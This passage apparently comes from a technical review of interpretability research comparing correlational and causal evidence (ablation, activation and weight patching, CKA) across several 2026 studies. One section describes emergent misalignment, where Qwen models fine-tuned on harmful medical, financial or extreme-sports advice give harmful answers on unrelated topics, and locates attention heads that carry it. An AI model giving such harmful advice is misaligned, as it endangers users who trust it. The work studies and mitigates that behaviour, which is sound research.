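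Rerouting of this kind seems to be common in Pythia's pretraining. Yao and colleagues also followed ten copies of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds. Their median accuracy fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end of pretraining, and none of the ten had the same three leading heads at both points. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter and starts from a trained model, so it may cause such rerouting less often.

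### Three misaligned models with heads in common

Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. A language model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

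To find the heads involved, Haseeb and Tahir took misaligned and aligned answers to the same 50 prompts. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over each kind of answer and used the difference between the averages as a direction associated with misalignment. They then copied one head's contribution at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this turned the base model's residual stream towards that direction. They measured this at the last token of the prompt in layer 23 of 36, which left 368 heads in earlier layers to rank.

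Three heads were in the top five for all three models: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21, and head 3 in layer 18. All the top-five heads are in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. If each model's top five were picked at random from those 96, the three sets would have about 0.01 heads in common on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence.

It may not be specific to misalignment, however. All three models have the same base, and some heads may affect layer 23 strongly after any fine-tuning. The three directions also come from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, and the three training runs used the same seed. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth adapter on good medical advice, and ranking its heads in the same way would be a useful control. In a different check, they restored base contributions in this benign model at the medical model's five heads, which hardly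 changed its preference between misaligned and aligned answers.

Haseeb and Tahir's main experiment tested whether the five heads cause misaligned answers. As the fine-tuned model generated each answer, they ran the base model on the same text and, at every token, replaced the fine-tuned model's contributions at the five heads with the base model's. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in every layer as the selected set.

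| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, unchanged model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Base contributions at the five selected heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Base contributions at random heads, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Selected minus random, in points | −10.6 | −42.8 | −31.5 |
| 95% interval for that difference | −20.2 to −1.7 | −53.9 to −31.9 | −44.7 to −19.7 |

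In each model, intervening on the selected heads reduced misalignment more than intervening on any of the ten random sets. The number of coherent answers also rose in all three models, for instance from 118 to 132 of 144 in the finance model. This matters because incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so an intervention that only damaged the text would also lower the misalignment rate. Scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one.

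This is good causal evidence for the finance and sports models, where about three quarters of the misaligned answers disappeared. In the medical model, only 41% did, and the interval for the comparison with random heads almost reaches zero. This difference fits an earlier measurement, in which copying all five heads into the base model produced about 22% of the medical model's full shift towards its direction, compared with 48% for finance and 52% for sports. Most of the medical model's change presumably reaches layer 23 through other components.

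The experiment used only nine test prompts. Each percentage in the table for a single set of heads comes from 144 answers, 16 per prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Haseeb and Tahir account for this by resampling whole prompts, though intervals from so few prompts are often too narrow. The unchanged models also gave more misaligned answers on these nine prompts than on the 168 others, so the size of the reductions could differ on other prompts. With ten random sets, the smallest possible p-value for a single model is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agreement among three models is more convincing than any single model's result.

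Haseeb and Tahir then exchanged the outputs of the three common heads between models to see whether they do the same job. They measured each model's preference between fixed answers, defined as the average log probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. If S is the receiving model's normal preference, S_base its preference with the base model's outputs at the three heads, and S_donor its preference with another fine-tuned model's outputs, the recovered share is

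(S_donor − S_base) / (S − S_base).

The average recovered share ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. The table shows each share in brackets after the average increase in preference over the base model's outputs.

| Receiving model | Outputs from medical | Outputs from finance | Outputs from sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 | 0.058 (1.10) | 0.055 (1.19) |
| Finance | 0.070 (0.59) | 0.120 | 0.111 (0.98) |
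| Sports | 0.081 (0.83) | 0.109 (1.04) | 0.100 |

The highest share is 1.19, even though the sports model's outputs have a slightly smaller average effect in the medical model than the medical model's own outputs do (0.055 compared with 0.057). The share is above 1 because Haseeb and Tahir averaged the shares for individual prompts, and one prompt, on which the medical model's own heads had almost no effect, had a share of 2.73.

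The three heads are partly interchangeable, but on these nine prompts the later components of the finance and medical models appear to respond differently to the same signal. Replacing the base model's head outputs with the finance model's is the same change in both models, because the text is the same. Yet it raises the preference by 0.120 in the finance model and by only 0.058 in the medical one, so models can evidently share important heads without sharing the whole pathway.

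### Where a change appears and where training made it

Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that restoring a head's base contribution also removes the effects of changes in earlier layers, so their experiment can't locate the responsible weights. Weight patching, which transplants a component's weights instead of its activation, can come closer to locating them.

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching on Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version. They used six formatting instructions, such as writing the whole answer in capitals, for which they could find a reliable internal direction. For the capitals instruction, activation patching gave the highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers and to nearby neurons. Weight patching scored MLP neurons in the early layers highest, and the two sets of top-scoring components overlapped little.

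In further tests, Sun and colleagues found that ablating a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced the tuned model's ability to write in capitals, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. This fits an account in which instruction tuning changed the early neurons, and the middle-layer heads collect their signal and pass it on. Neurons in later layers then appear to turn the signal into the required output.

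They also traced which neurons supply the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. In the 3B model, an average of 35% of the traced neurons were also on the weight-patching list. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because neurons whose weights changed a lot will tend to rank high on both lists. The tracing score and the score that Sun and colleagues use to screen neurons for weight patching both multiply each change in a weight by a gradient.

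The screening score is only an estimate. Computing it exactly, by patching every neuron's weights, took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model, while the estimate took less than half a minute for each. The top 1,000 neurons by exact and estimated score overlapped by 80% in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model. The method may also favour neurons over heads. It transplants all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because several heads may share the same key and value matrices. It would therefore miss any change that training made to the key and value matrices.

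Even so, the contrast between the two lists is a good reason not to assume that a component has changed just because its activation is important. Transplanting the Value Fetchers' weights from Goat into Llama would show whether the arithmetic training improved those heads themselves.

The token positions at which a change takes effect also matter. While a transformer writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, and those tokens can influence later ones only through this cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) took three base models and 12 LoRA fine-tunes of each, and had the base model write an answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. If the base model then behaves like the fine-tuned one, the changed weights took effect while the fine-tuned model processed the earlier text.

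Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the cache. The base model acquired them when it read the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it read the base model's. Skills such as extracting records from text generally did not transfer, so they depend more on the changed weights when the model generates text. Misalignment behaved more like a habit. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave no misaligned answers by itself, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far.

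A few positions accounted for much of the effect, including the last token of the prompt and some tokens of the system prompt and chat template. These tokens were identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to write the new behavior there. A cache covers all layers, so the experiment can't identify the heads involved. But it supports Haseeb and Tahir's choice to search for heads at the end of the prompt, since both studies trained their adapters at the same rank and learning rate. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models relied less on their own cache, so misalignment may take a different route in more heavily trained models.

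## Studies that correlate and intervene on the same networks

Six studies from 2026 both observed and intervened on the same networks. Two compare models that share weights or layers. The others look at groups of heads, parallel streams or learned features, or compare independent models. The observational and causal evidence agree in some studies and seem to conflict in others, often because the two measurements covered different components or addressed different questions.

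### Ablating communities of heads

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped heads by their joint activity and then ablated the groups. The earlier correlation maps of GPT-2 small had recovered known indirect-object heads, but nobody had ablated the communities of heads in those maps. Xu used OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, with 2,000 synthetic sequences that test copying from a repeated pattern and 2,000 passages of natural text.

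For each example, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any position. This measures how focused a head is, but not where it looks or what it writes. A head's state s was +1 if this weight was above the head's median and −1 otherwise. Xu then fitted a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ ).

Here hᵢ is head i's own tendency towards +1, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if heads i and j tend to be in the same state, given the states of all the other heads. The exact probabilities require a sum over every combination of states, or 2²⁵⁶ of them for the 256 heads of OLMo 1B. Xu avoided this by predicting each head from all the others with logistic regression, using the fact that

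log( P(sᵢ = +1 | others) / P(sᵢ = −1 | others) ) = 2hᵢ + 2 Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ.

Like a partial correlation, a coupling excludes associations between two heads that arise only through a third. But it controls only for other heads, so two heads that respond to the same direction in the residual stream can still have a strong coupling. Controlling for other heads may not have helped much here, since groupings based on mutual information, a simpler pairwise measure, matched known types of heads about twice as well in the dense models.

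A clustering algorithm then grouped heads that were strongly coupled to one another. Xu zeroed the outputs of one group and did the same for five random sets of equal size. The z-scores below show how far the group's effect was from the average random effect, in standard deviations of the five random effects.

| Model and text | Heads in the group | Change in loss | Average change, random heads | z for loss | z for accuracy |
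|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5, in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.8 | −2.0 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25, in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10, in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.6 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9, in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 2.0 | −9.9 |
| OLMoE, natural (selected passages) | 22, in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 | −0.2 |

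All four groups in the dense models (the first four rows) pass Xu's test, which requires the loss to rise and accuracy to fall. The two synthetic results are weak. OLMo 1B got only 20 of the 2,000 synthetic sequences (1%) right before the ablation and five afterwards. Its loss was 9.5, not far below the 10.8 it would get by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, so it had hardly any ability to lose. Five controls also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so even if the random effects follow a normal distribution, z must exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Neither synthetic loss result does.

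The natural-text results are more convincing. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. The z-score of 36 exaggerates the effect because the five random sets of heads happened to have very similar effects, and the rise in loss was smaller than in the synthetic test. Depth could also explain part of the effect. Xu's general procedure draws the random heads from the whole model, and only the synthetic tests explicitly restricted them to the group's layers. Both natural-text groups are in the first quarter of the model, where heads feed nearly all later computation and may matter more regardless of their group.

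Prior knowledge also influenced which groups Xu tested. Xu first classified heads by the positions they attend to, then chose the number of clusters that best matched this classification and favoured groups whose classified heads were of one type. The tests therefore show that joint activity combined with known labels can find important heads, but they provide less evidence about joint activity alone.

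Xu recommends the logit of the correct token as the main measure of damage, but this can mislead. In Pythia 1B on natural text, the logit fell by 3.00, with a z of −52.5, while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers compensated for the missing heads. But the loss is

log( Σₖ exp(zₖ) ) − z_correct,

where zₖ is the logit of token k. If the second term fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95, so the competing logits fell almost as much. Lowering every logit equally changes no prediction. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the heads mattered.

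### A strong signal that failed the ablation test

In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. On natural text, Xu's clusters in this model did not match the known types of heads. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.006.

Xu suspected that different routes through the experts produce different patterns of joint activity, which cancel out when the passages are pooled. Xu therefore divided the passages into four sets by their routing and fitted each set separately. The index rose to 0.191 in one set of 637 passages. Ten random divisions of the same passages gave an average of 0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the index for that set was 3.05 standard deviations above the random average.

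Ablating a group of heads from this set nevertheless lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 passages and by 1.25 on the others, while ablating random heads lowered it much less. The group therefore had an unusually large effect, but if it were a circuit that helps the model predict these passages, we would expect ablating it to raise the loss on them.

The failure concerns a single group, and the statistical signal provides little evidence about that group. The index measures how well the whole clustering matches the known types, but only two of the 22 ablated heads had a known type. Xu also did not ablate the model's clusters from the synthetic text, which had matched the known types about as well as those in the dense models. Not all the measures agree, either. On the 637 passages, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, as expected if the ablation did damage, although Xu describes this as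 the wrong direction. The loss is more informative because it compares that logit with those of the other tokens.

A head's attention pattern during training can mislead about its causal importance. Xu identified the heads that attend to the first token by the end of OLMo 1B's training, then ablated them in the checkpoint from 2 billion training tokens. At that point they did not yet attend to the first token, but ablating them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than random ablations did. In Pythia 1B, heads that attend to the previous token already had a clear pattern after 1 billion tokens, yet ablating them did not lower accuracy and gave a slightly better loss than ablating random heads.

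### Layers that change and layers that matter

Fine-tuning raises the same question of whether the parts that change most are also the parts that matter most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that made the correlation maps, studied this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, using two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation.

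To measure change, they compared each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ/bⱼ),

where aⱼ is the old weight on position j and bⱼ the new one. It is 0 if the weights are identical. They averaged it over the heads in each layer and also computed CKA between the two models' streams. To measure importance, they applied edge attribution patching to the fine-tuned model, kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

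The layers whose attention changed most were often not those with the highest importance scores. CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of each network. Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the change in attention, with a normalised entropy of 0.40 to 0.74. This measure is 1 when all layers have equal scores. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, it would be 0.5 if four layers were equally important and the rest had no importance. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak, but they judge this from the layer profiles and do not report a correlation.

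Both measurements can be correct even when they don't match here. A layer can be essential for translation without changing if it already computed what was needed before fine-tuning, and another layer can change a great deal without affecting the answer. To test which changes matter, a researcher would patch the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model and see at which layers this removes the new ability.

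Li and colleagues did verify that the high-scoring connections matter in the fine-tuned models. Patching the top 400 with activations from masked inputs lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The drop from random patching is surprisingly large. Llama-2-7B lost more than half its performance, although it has about 1.6 million connections (counting those into queries, keys and values separately) and a random 400 would rarely include even one of the top 400. The same paper reports that keeping only the top 400 connections and removing the rest preserves at least 90% of performance, which is hard to reconcile with the random patching result if the interventions were comparable.

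Li and colleagues tested shared components more directly. For a pair of tasks, they identified the components important for both, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations they report, the model performed better on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The relative improvements ranged from 2.05% to 84.34%, where a rise from 20 to 37 points would count as 85%. The largest was for Qwen2-0.5B trained on questions and tested on translation.

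This supports the idea that changing shared components causes some of the interference between tasks. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, and the experiment has no control that freezes the same number of randomly chosen components. It would also help to know how much performance on the first task fell.

### A distilled student that lost one ability and kept another

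Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the streams of GPT-2 and its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. With layers matched by proportional depth, CKA averaged 0.921, falling from 0.9998 in the first pair to an average of 0.790 in the last pairs. With layers matched by number, the average was 0.752.

Accuracy on the indirect-object task nevertheless fell from 94.8% to 35.2%. This is below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the two names, because the student usually preferred the repeated name. It did much better on the task of naming a later year, giving later years a total probability of 0.750, or 87.7% of the teacher's 0.855.

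A single average CKA could not have predicted both results. The measurement was also poorly suited to the question because it used simple children's stories instead of the prompts for either task, and averaged the stream over all positions in each story. The indirect-object task depends on a signal at the final token, and in a 128-token text, a change at one position contributes only 1/128 of its size to the average.

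The interventions don't fully explain the contrast either. On the indirect-object task, patching seven heads in the student had almost no effect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka chose these heads by their numbers in the teacher, and regard the name movers in layers 9 and 10 as missing from the six-layer student. But they match the student's layer 4 with the teacher's layer 9. If heads kept their numbers when the layers were copied, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 would correspond to heads 4.6 and 4.9, which the patching did not test. A separate search compared the name movers with the 20 student components that contributed most to the output and found no head that attended selectively to the right name, so the circuit may well have disappeared.

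For the later-year task, patching two early heads that read the first year closed 52% and 47% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts in the student, compared with 61% and 56% in the teacher. The claim that the student's head 4.1 replaced the teacher's head 9.1 is based on their similar attention patterns and direct contributions to the output. A proper test would patch 4.1 and its connections to the early heads.

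### Fourteen models on 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether independently developed models that represent problems similarly also solve them similarly. They ran 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. Representational similarity, measured by CKA at the last token of the prompt, averaged 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. Mathematics was the only domain where similarity was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

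Two more comparisons suggest that CKA is a poor guide to how models reach their answers. CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Models with random weights also had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

Small samples inflate CKA, so high scores on subsets of about 200 problems may not be evidence of similarity. The average for trained models was much lower on all 800 problems, although the choice of layers could also explain the difference.

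Usama and Chang then divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models read a problem in similar ways but answer it in different ways. A drop this large is hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 they also report in deep layers.

The causal test began with a probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct, which was then applied to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed 1.5% of answers. That test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved. If it covered every model, it included 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. On a larger set of problems and eight models, 5.5%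 of answers changed.

This does not show that the shared representations are unused. A direction that predicts whether a model will succeed may reflect the problem's difficulty, and removing that information would not necessarily change the answer. Zeroing single heads had a much greater effect, changing up to 63% of one model's answers on 30 problems. Those heads may represent the problem, or the model may need them for any text.

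### Parallel streams in one model

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observed and ablated the same components. They trained a model with 781 million parameters and four parallel residual streams, numbered 0 to 3. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, computes one update, and writes it back to all four in different amounts. In the middle layers, the streams formed two pairs by CKA similarity, 0 with 2 and 1 with 3.

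Working one layer at a time, Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's normal and changed predictions. They then restored one of the two streams. The table converts their results into the share of the divergence that remained when only one stream was set to zero, averaged over layers.

| Pair | High CKA | Only the first missing | Only the second missing |
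|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | yes | 25% | 19% |
| 1 and 3 | yes | 18% | 33% |
| 0 and 1 | no | 41% | 16% |
| 0 and 3 | no | 34% | 29% |
| 1 and 2 | no | 19% | 42% |
| 2 and 3 | no | 28% | 27% |

Streams 1 and 3 have similar representations but are not equally important. Restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage, compared with 67% for stream 1. Streams 0 and 2 are closer in importance, and Peng and colleagues consider them functionally redundant.

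The result for streams 0 and 2 could also arise without redundancy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams shift the output equally and in the same direction, and neither is a backup for the other, removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one and roughly quadruples the divergence. Restoring either stream then undoes about 75% of the damage, which is close to the observed result. Some changes in the experiment were not small, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

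CKA was still somewhat useful for identifying related streams. The two pairs with high CKA have the lowest combined totals in the table, at 45% and 51%, compared with 56% to 62% for the others. Redundant streams would produce this pattern, as would streams with similar effects on the output. However, CKA could not show that stream 1 matters less than stream 3.

### A 91–95% overlap in single-cell models

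*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that in Geneformer, a transformer that reads the active genes in a cell as a list of tokens, 91% to 95% of the targets found by intervention were also targets in a co-activation map. This looks like the clearest agreement between the two methods.

The components here are features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each of Geneformer's 18 layers has 4,608 such features, of which 32 are active at a time. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, measured co-activation with pointwise mutual information,

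PMI(i, j) = log₂( P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) ),

where P(i, j) is the share of positions at which both features are active. If two features are each active at 1% of positions and occur together at 0.1%, they coincide ten times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is 3.3.

To build the causal map, Kendiukhov set one feature at a time to zero in 200 cells and measured every feature in later layers. A later feature counted as a target if its average change exceeded half a standard deviation and it changed in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. The overlap is the share of these causal targets that were also co-activation targets.

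| Layers | Causal targets | Co-activation targets | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,113 | 4,101 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 996 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 881 | 4,205 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

The last column divides the number of co-activation targets by the number of features that ever become active in the target layer (about 4,580 to 4,600). Nearly every active feature is a co-activation target, so even a random list of features would have the same overlap.

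The two maps also used different source features. Kendiukhov chose 30 well-annotated features per layer for the ablations, while the co-activation map used frequently active ones. The two sets had no features in common, so no connection appears in both maps, and the result provides no evidence that co-activation predicts influence. A useful test would use the same source features for both maps and check whether the pairs with the highest PMI also had the largest causal effects.

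### When the two kinds of evidence agree

Correlation predicts the effect of an ablation only if components that are active together also affect the output in similar ways. Suppose a later component reads

y = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

from n heads, whose activations aᵢ have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other. Replacing all n activations with their averages removes a contribution to y with a variance of

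Σwᵢ² + ρ · ( (Σwᵢ)² − Σwᵢ² ).

If ten heads each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of their weighted sum is 55 when every weight is 1, but only 5 when half the weights are 1 and half are −1. If the heads were uncorrelated, it would be 10 for either set of weights. The correlation map doesn't change with the weights because it contains only ρ. Co-activation can therefore make a community more or less important, depending on whether later components add its members together or subtract some from others.

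The studies also differ in how directly they compare the two kinds of evidence.

| Study | Observed | Changed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Groups of heads | The same groups | Mostly, in dense models; no, in the mixture of experts |
| Peng and colleagues | Parallel streams | The same streams | Partial |
| Li and colleagues | Average change per layer | 400 connections | Weak |
| Faumi and Sumanathilaka | Streams averaged over positions | Individual heads | CKA did not predict which ability survived |
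| Usama and Chang | Streams in 14 models | Directions that predict correctness, and single heads | Different questions |
| Kendiukhov | Pairs of features | Pairs with other source features | No better than chance |

Correlations and interventions agree best in the two studies that observed and changed the same components. This fits the idea that differences in the unit of analysis explain much of the disagreement in the other studies. CKA for a whole layer can't identify which of its heads is essential, and an average change in attention can hide a large change in one head. But six studies with different models and methods can't establish this, and the mixture-of-experts result shows that using the same heads doesn't guarantee that the two will agree.

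Results also depend on the input text. When Xu built communities from synthetic and natural text in the same model, the normalised mutual information between the two sets of communities was only 0.10 to 0.42, so a community found on one kind of text may not exist on another. This makes the comparison in DistilGPT-2 especially weak, because its CKA was computed on stories and its circuit results came from short task prompts.

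Redundancy can make an intervention appear to contradict a correlation. If two heads write the same information and either is enough, they will be strongly correlated, but ablating one will do little. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, backup heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. Removing all of a community's members at once, as Xu did, is therefore a fairer test than removing them one by one.

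Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured how the effects of ablating features combine in Geneformer. Ablating two related features together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. The figure was 56% for the one set of three that mixed two biological processes, so the shortfall may be a general property of these ablations rather than specific to features that duplicate each other. Redundancy also can't explain why ablating the group in OLMoE improved its loss, because redundancy would shrink the effect, not reverse it.

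How researchers define overlap can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues compared the 400 connections in Llama-2-7B most important for classifying film reviews with the 400 most important for classifying reviews of businesses, and found that only 8% were in both sets. Yet fine-tuning on the film reviews improved performance on the business reviews by 89%. Two random sets of 400 would share about 0.025% of their connections, so 8% is over 300 times the chance level. The 95% overlap in Geneformer, by contrast, is no higher than chance.

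## Where interventions mislead

An intervention shows that changing a component changes the output under the experiment's conditions. Several researchers have tested whether such a result also describes what the component normally does, and found faults in most of the standard methods. Most of these faults can be at least partly fixed.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 when a name occurs twice, and a later component outputs the larger of their two values, y = max(a, b).

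| Ablated | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two attention heads is enough to produce a behaviour, ablating one has no effect, but ablating both removes it. Finding such heads by ablating every combination would take many runs, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run one head at a time takes fewer runs in this case, because restoring either head restores the behaviour.

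The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit are harder to find because they contribute more once the name movers are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the name movers first, then measures how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time with the model intact and 94% of the time after the removal, where chance is 50%. The method needs a known set of main heads to remove, so it can only complete a circuit that is already partly known.

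### Ablation strength and apparent self-repair

When ablating a component makes others seem to compensate, researchers call it self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one. They treat every ablation as a dose,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where v is the value the researcher gives the component. The calculation uses two matched prompts with opposite answers. m is the midpoint of the component's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the component its activation from the other prompt.

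In the earlier example, a head outputs 6 when the first name is right and 4 when the second is. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, a dose of 0. When the first name is right, zero ablation gives a dose of −5, which pushes the model toward the wrong name far more strongly than the head's normal signal for that name. When the second name is right, the dose is +5, which exaggerates the signal for the right name.

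Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. With those neurons at different doses, the contribution of a later component to the verdict was roughly

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution at dose 0 and γ is how strongly it responds. Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of them it was negative.

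One neuron in Gemma-2-9B had a negative γ of −0.73. Its "own" averaged −0.22, so it normally contributed −0.95, working against the right verdict. At dose 0 it contributed −0.22. A researcher running an ordinary ablation study would measure a gain of 0.73 and might call it repair, even though the neuron was still working against the right verdict, only less strongly. At dose −1 it contributed +0.51, which favored the right verdict.

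In the indirect-object circuit, Ahmad and colleagues changed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the formula, all with a negative γ. The value for 10.7, a negative name mover that normally lowers the logit of the right name, was by far the largest in magnitude at −0.89. The next largest was −0.13, for a backup name mover. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit therefore seems to come from 10.7 lowering that logit less than it normally does.

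A head can help normally and help more after an ablation, so backup heads aren't necessarily an illusion. For example, a head with an "own" of 0.3 and a γ of −0.1 contributes 0.2 normally and 0.3 after ablation (dose 0). Ablation also doesn't change the weights of the remaining components, so any response to it was in some sense already present in the model. The new finding is that the response is gradual, with no sign of a threshold at which it begins. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the response range. A curve fitted better, and the lines failed beyond a dose of −1.

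Removing heads can also reduce opposition from other heads and activate backup heads at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, while the net response of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't produce the backup response, so the signal that triggers it must take an indirect path.

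The remedy is to use several doses within the natural range and report them. Mean ablation alone doesn't guarantee a natural dose. Its median dose was about 0 for both 9.6 and 9.9, but individual doses fell outside the range −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs at 9.6 and 8% at 9.9.

### Interactions that single patches miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time can fail to show whether a patch would have the same effect if another component changed. For example, patching a name mover head might raise the logit difference by 0.5, but that result may not show whether the same patch would still raise it by 0.5 if an earlier head changed.

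Their simplest case is an affine connection, in which B's output is a constant multiple of A's output plus another constant. For example, let b = a, with both normally 1, and consider two possible mechanisms:

y₁ = a + b
y₂ = a + b + (a − 1)(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 3 and let B respond | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Set B to 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
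| Set A to 3 and hold B at 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The extra term in y₂ is zero whenever a = 1 or b = a. Any single patch satisfies one of these conditions, so no number of single patches could distinguish the two mechanisms.

Kadu and colleagues also calculate how much such patches can miss. A polynomial of degree three or less in two variables has 10 independent terms. Patching A and B separately, no matter how many values are used, determines only seven combinations of these terms, one from the normal state and three from each component. That leaves three, or 30%, undetermined. With five components, there are 56 terms and single patches determine 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

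These percentages apply to affine connections and cubic mechanisms, not to language models in general. Single patches can completely miss only terms of degree five or higher across a normalisation step, and no polynomial terms across a softmax. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches never completely missed a cubic term, but they often gave weak evidence. In 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both layers together.

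Their remedy is a four-point test. Let Y(u, v) be the output when the researcher sets A to u and B to v, and let a₀ and b₀ be the normal values. Then

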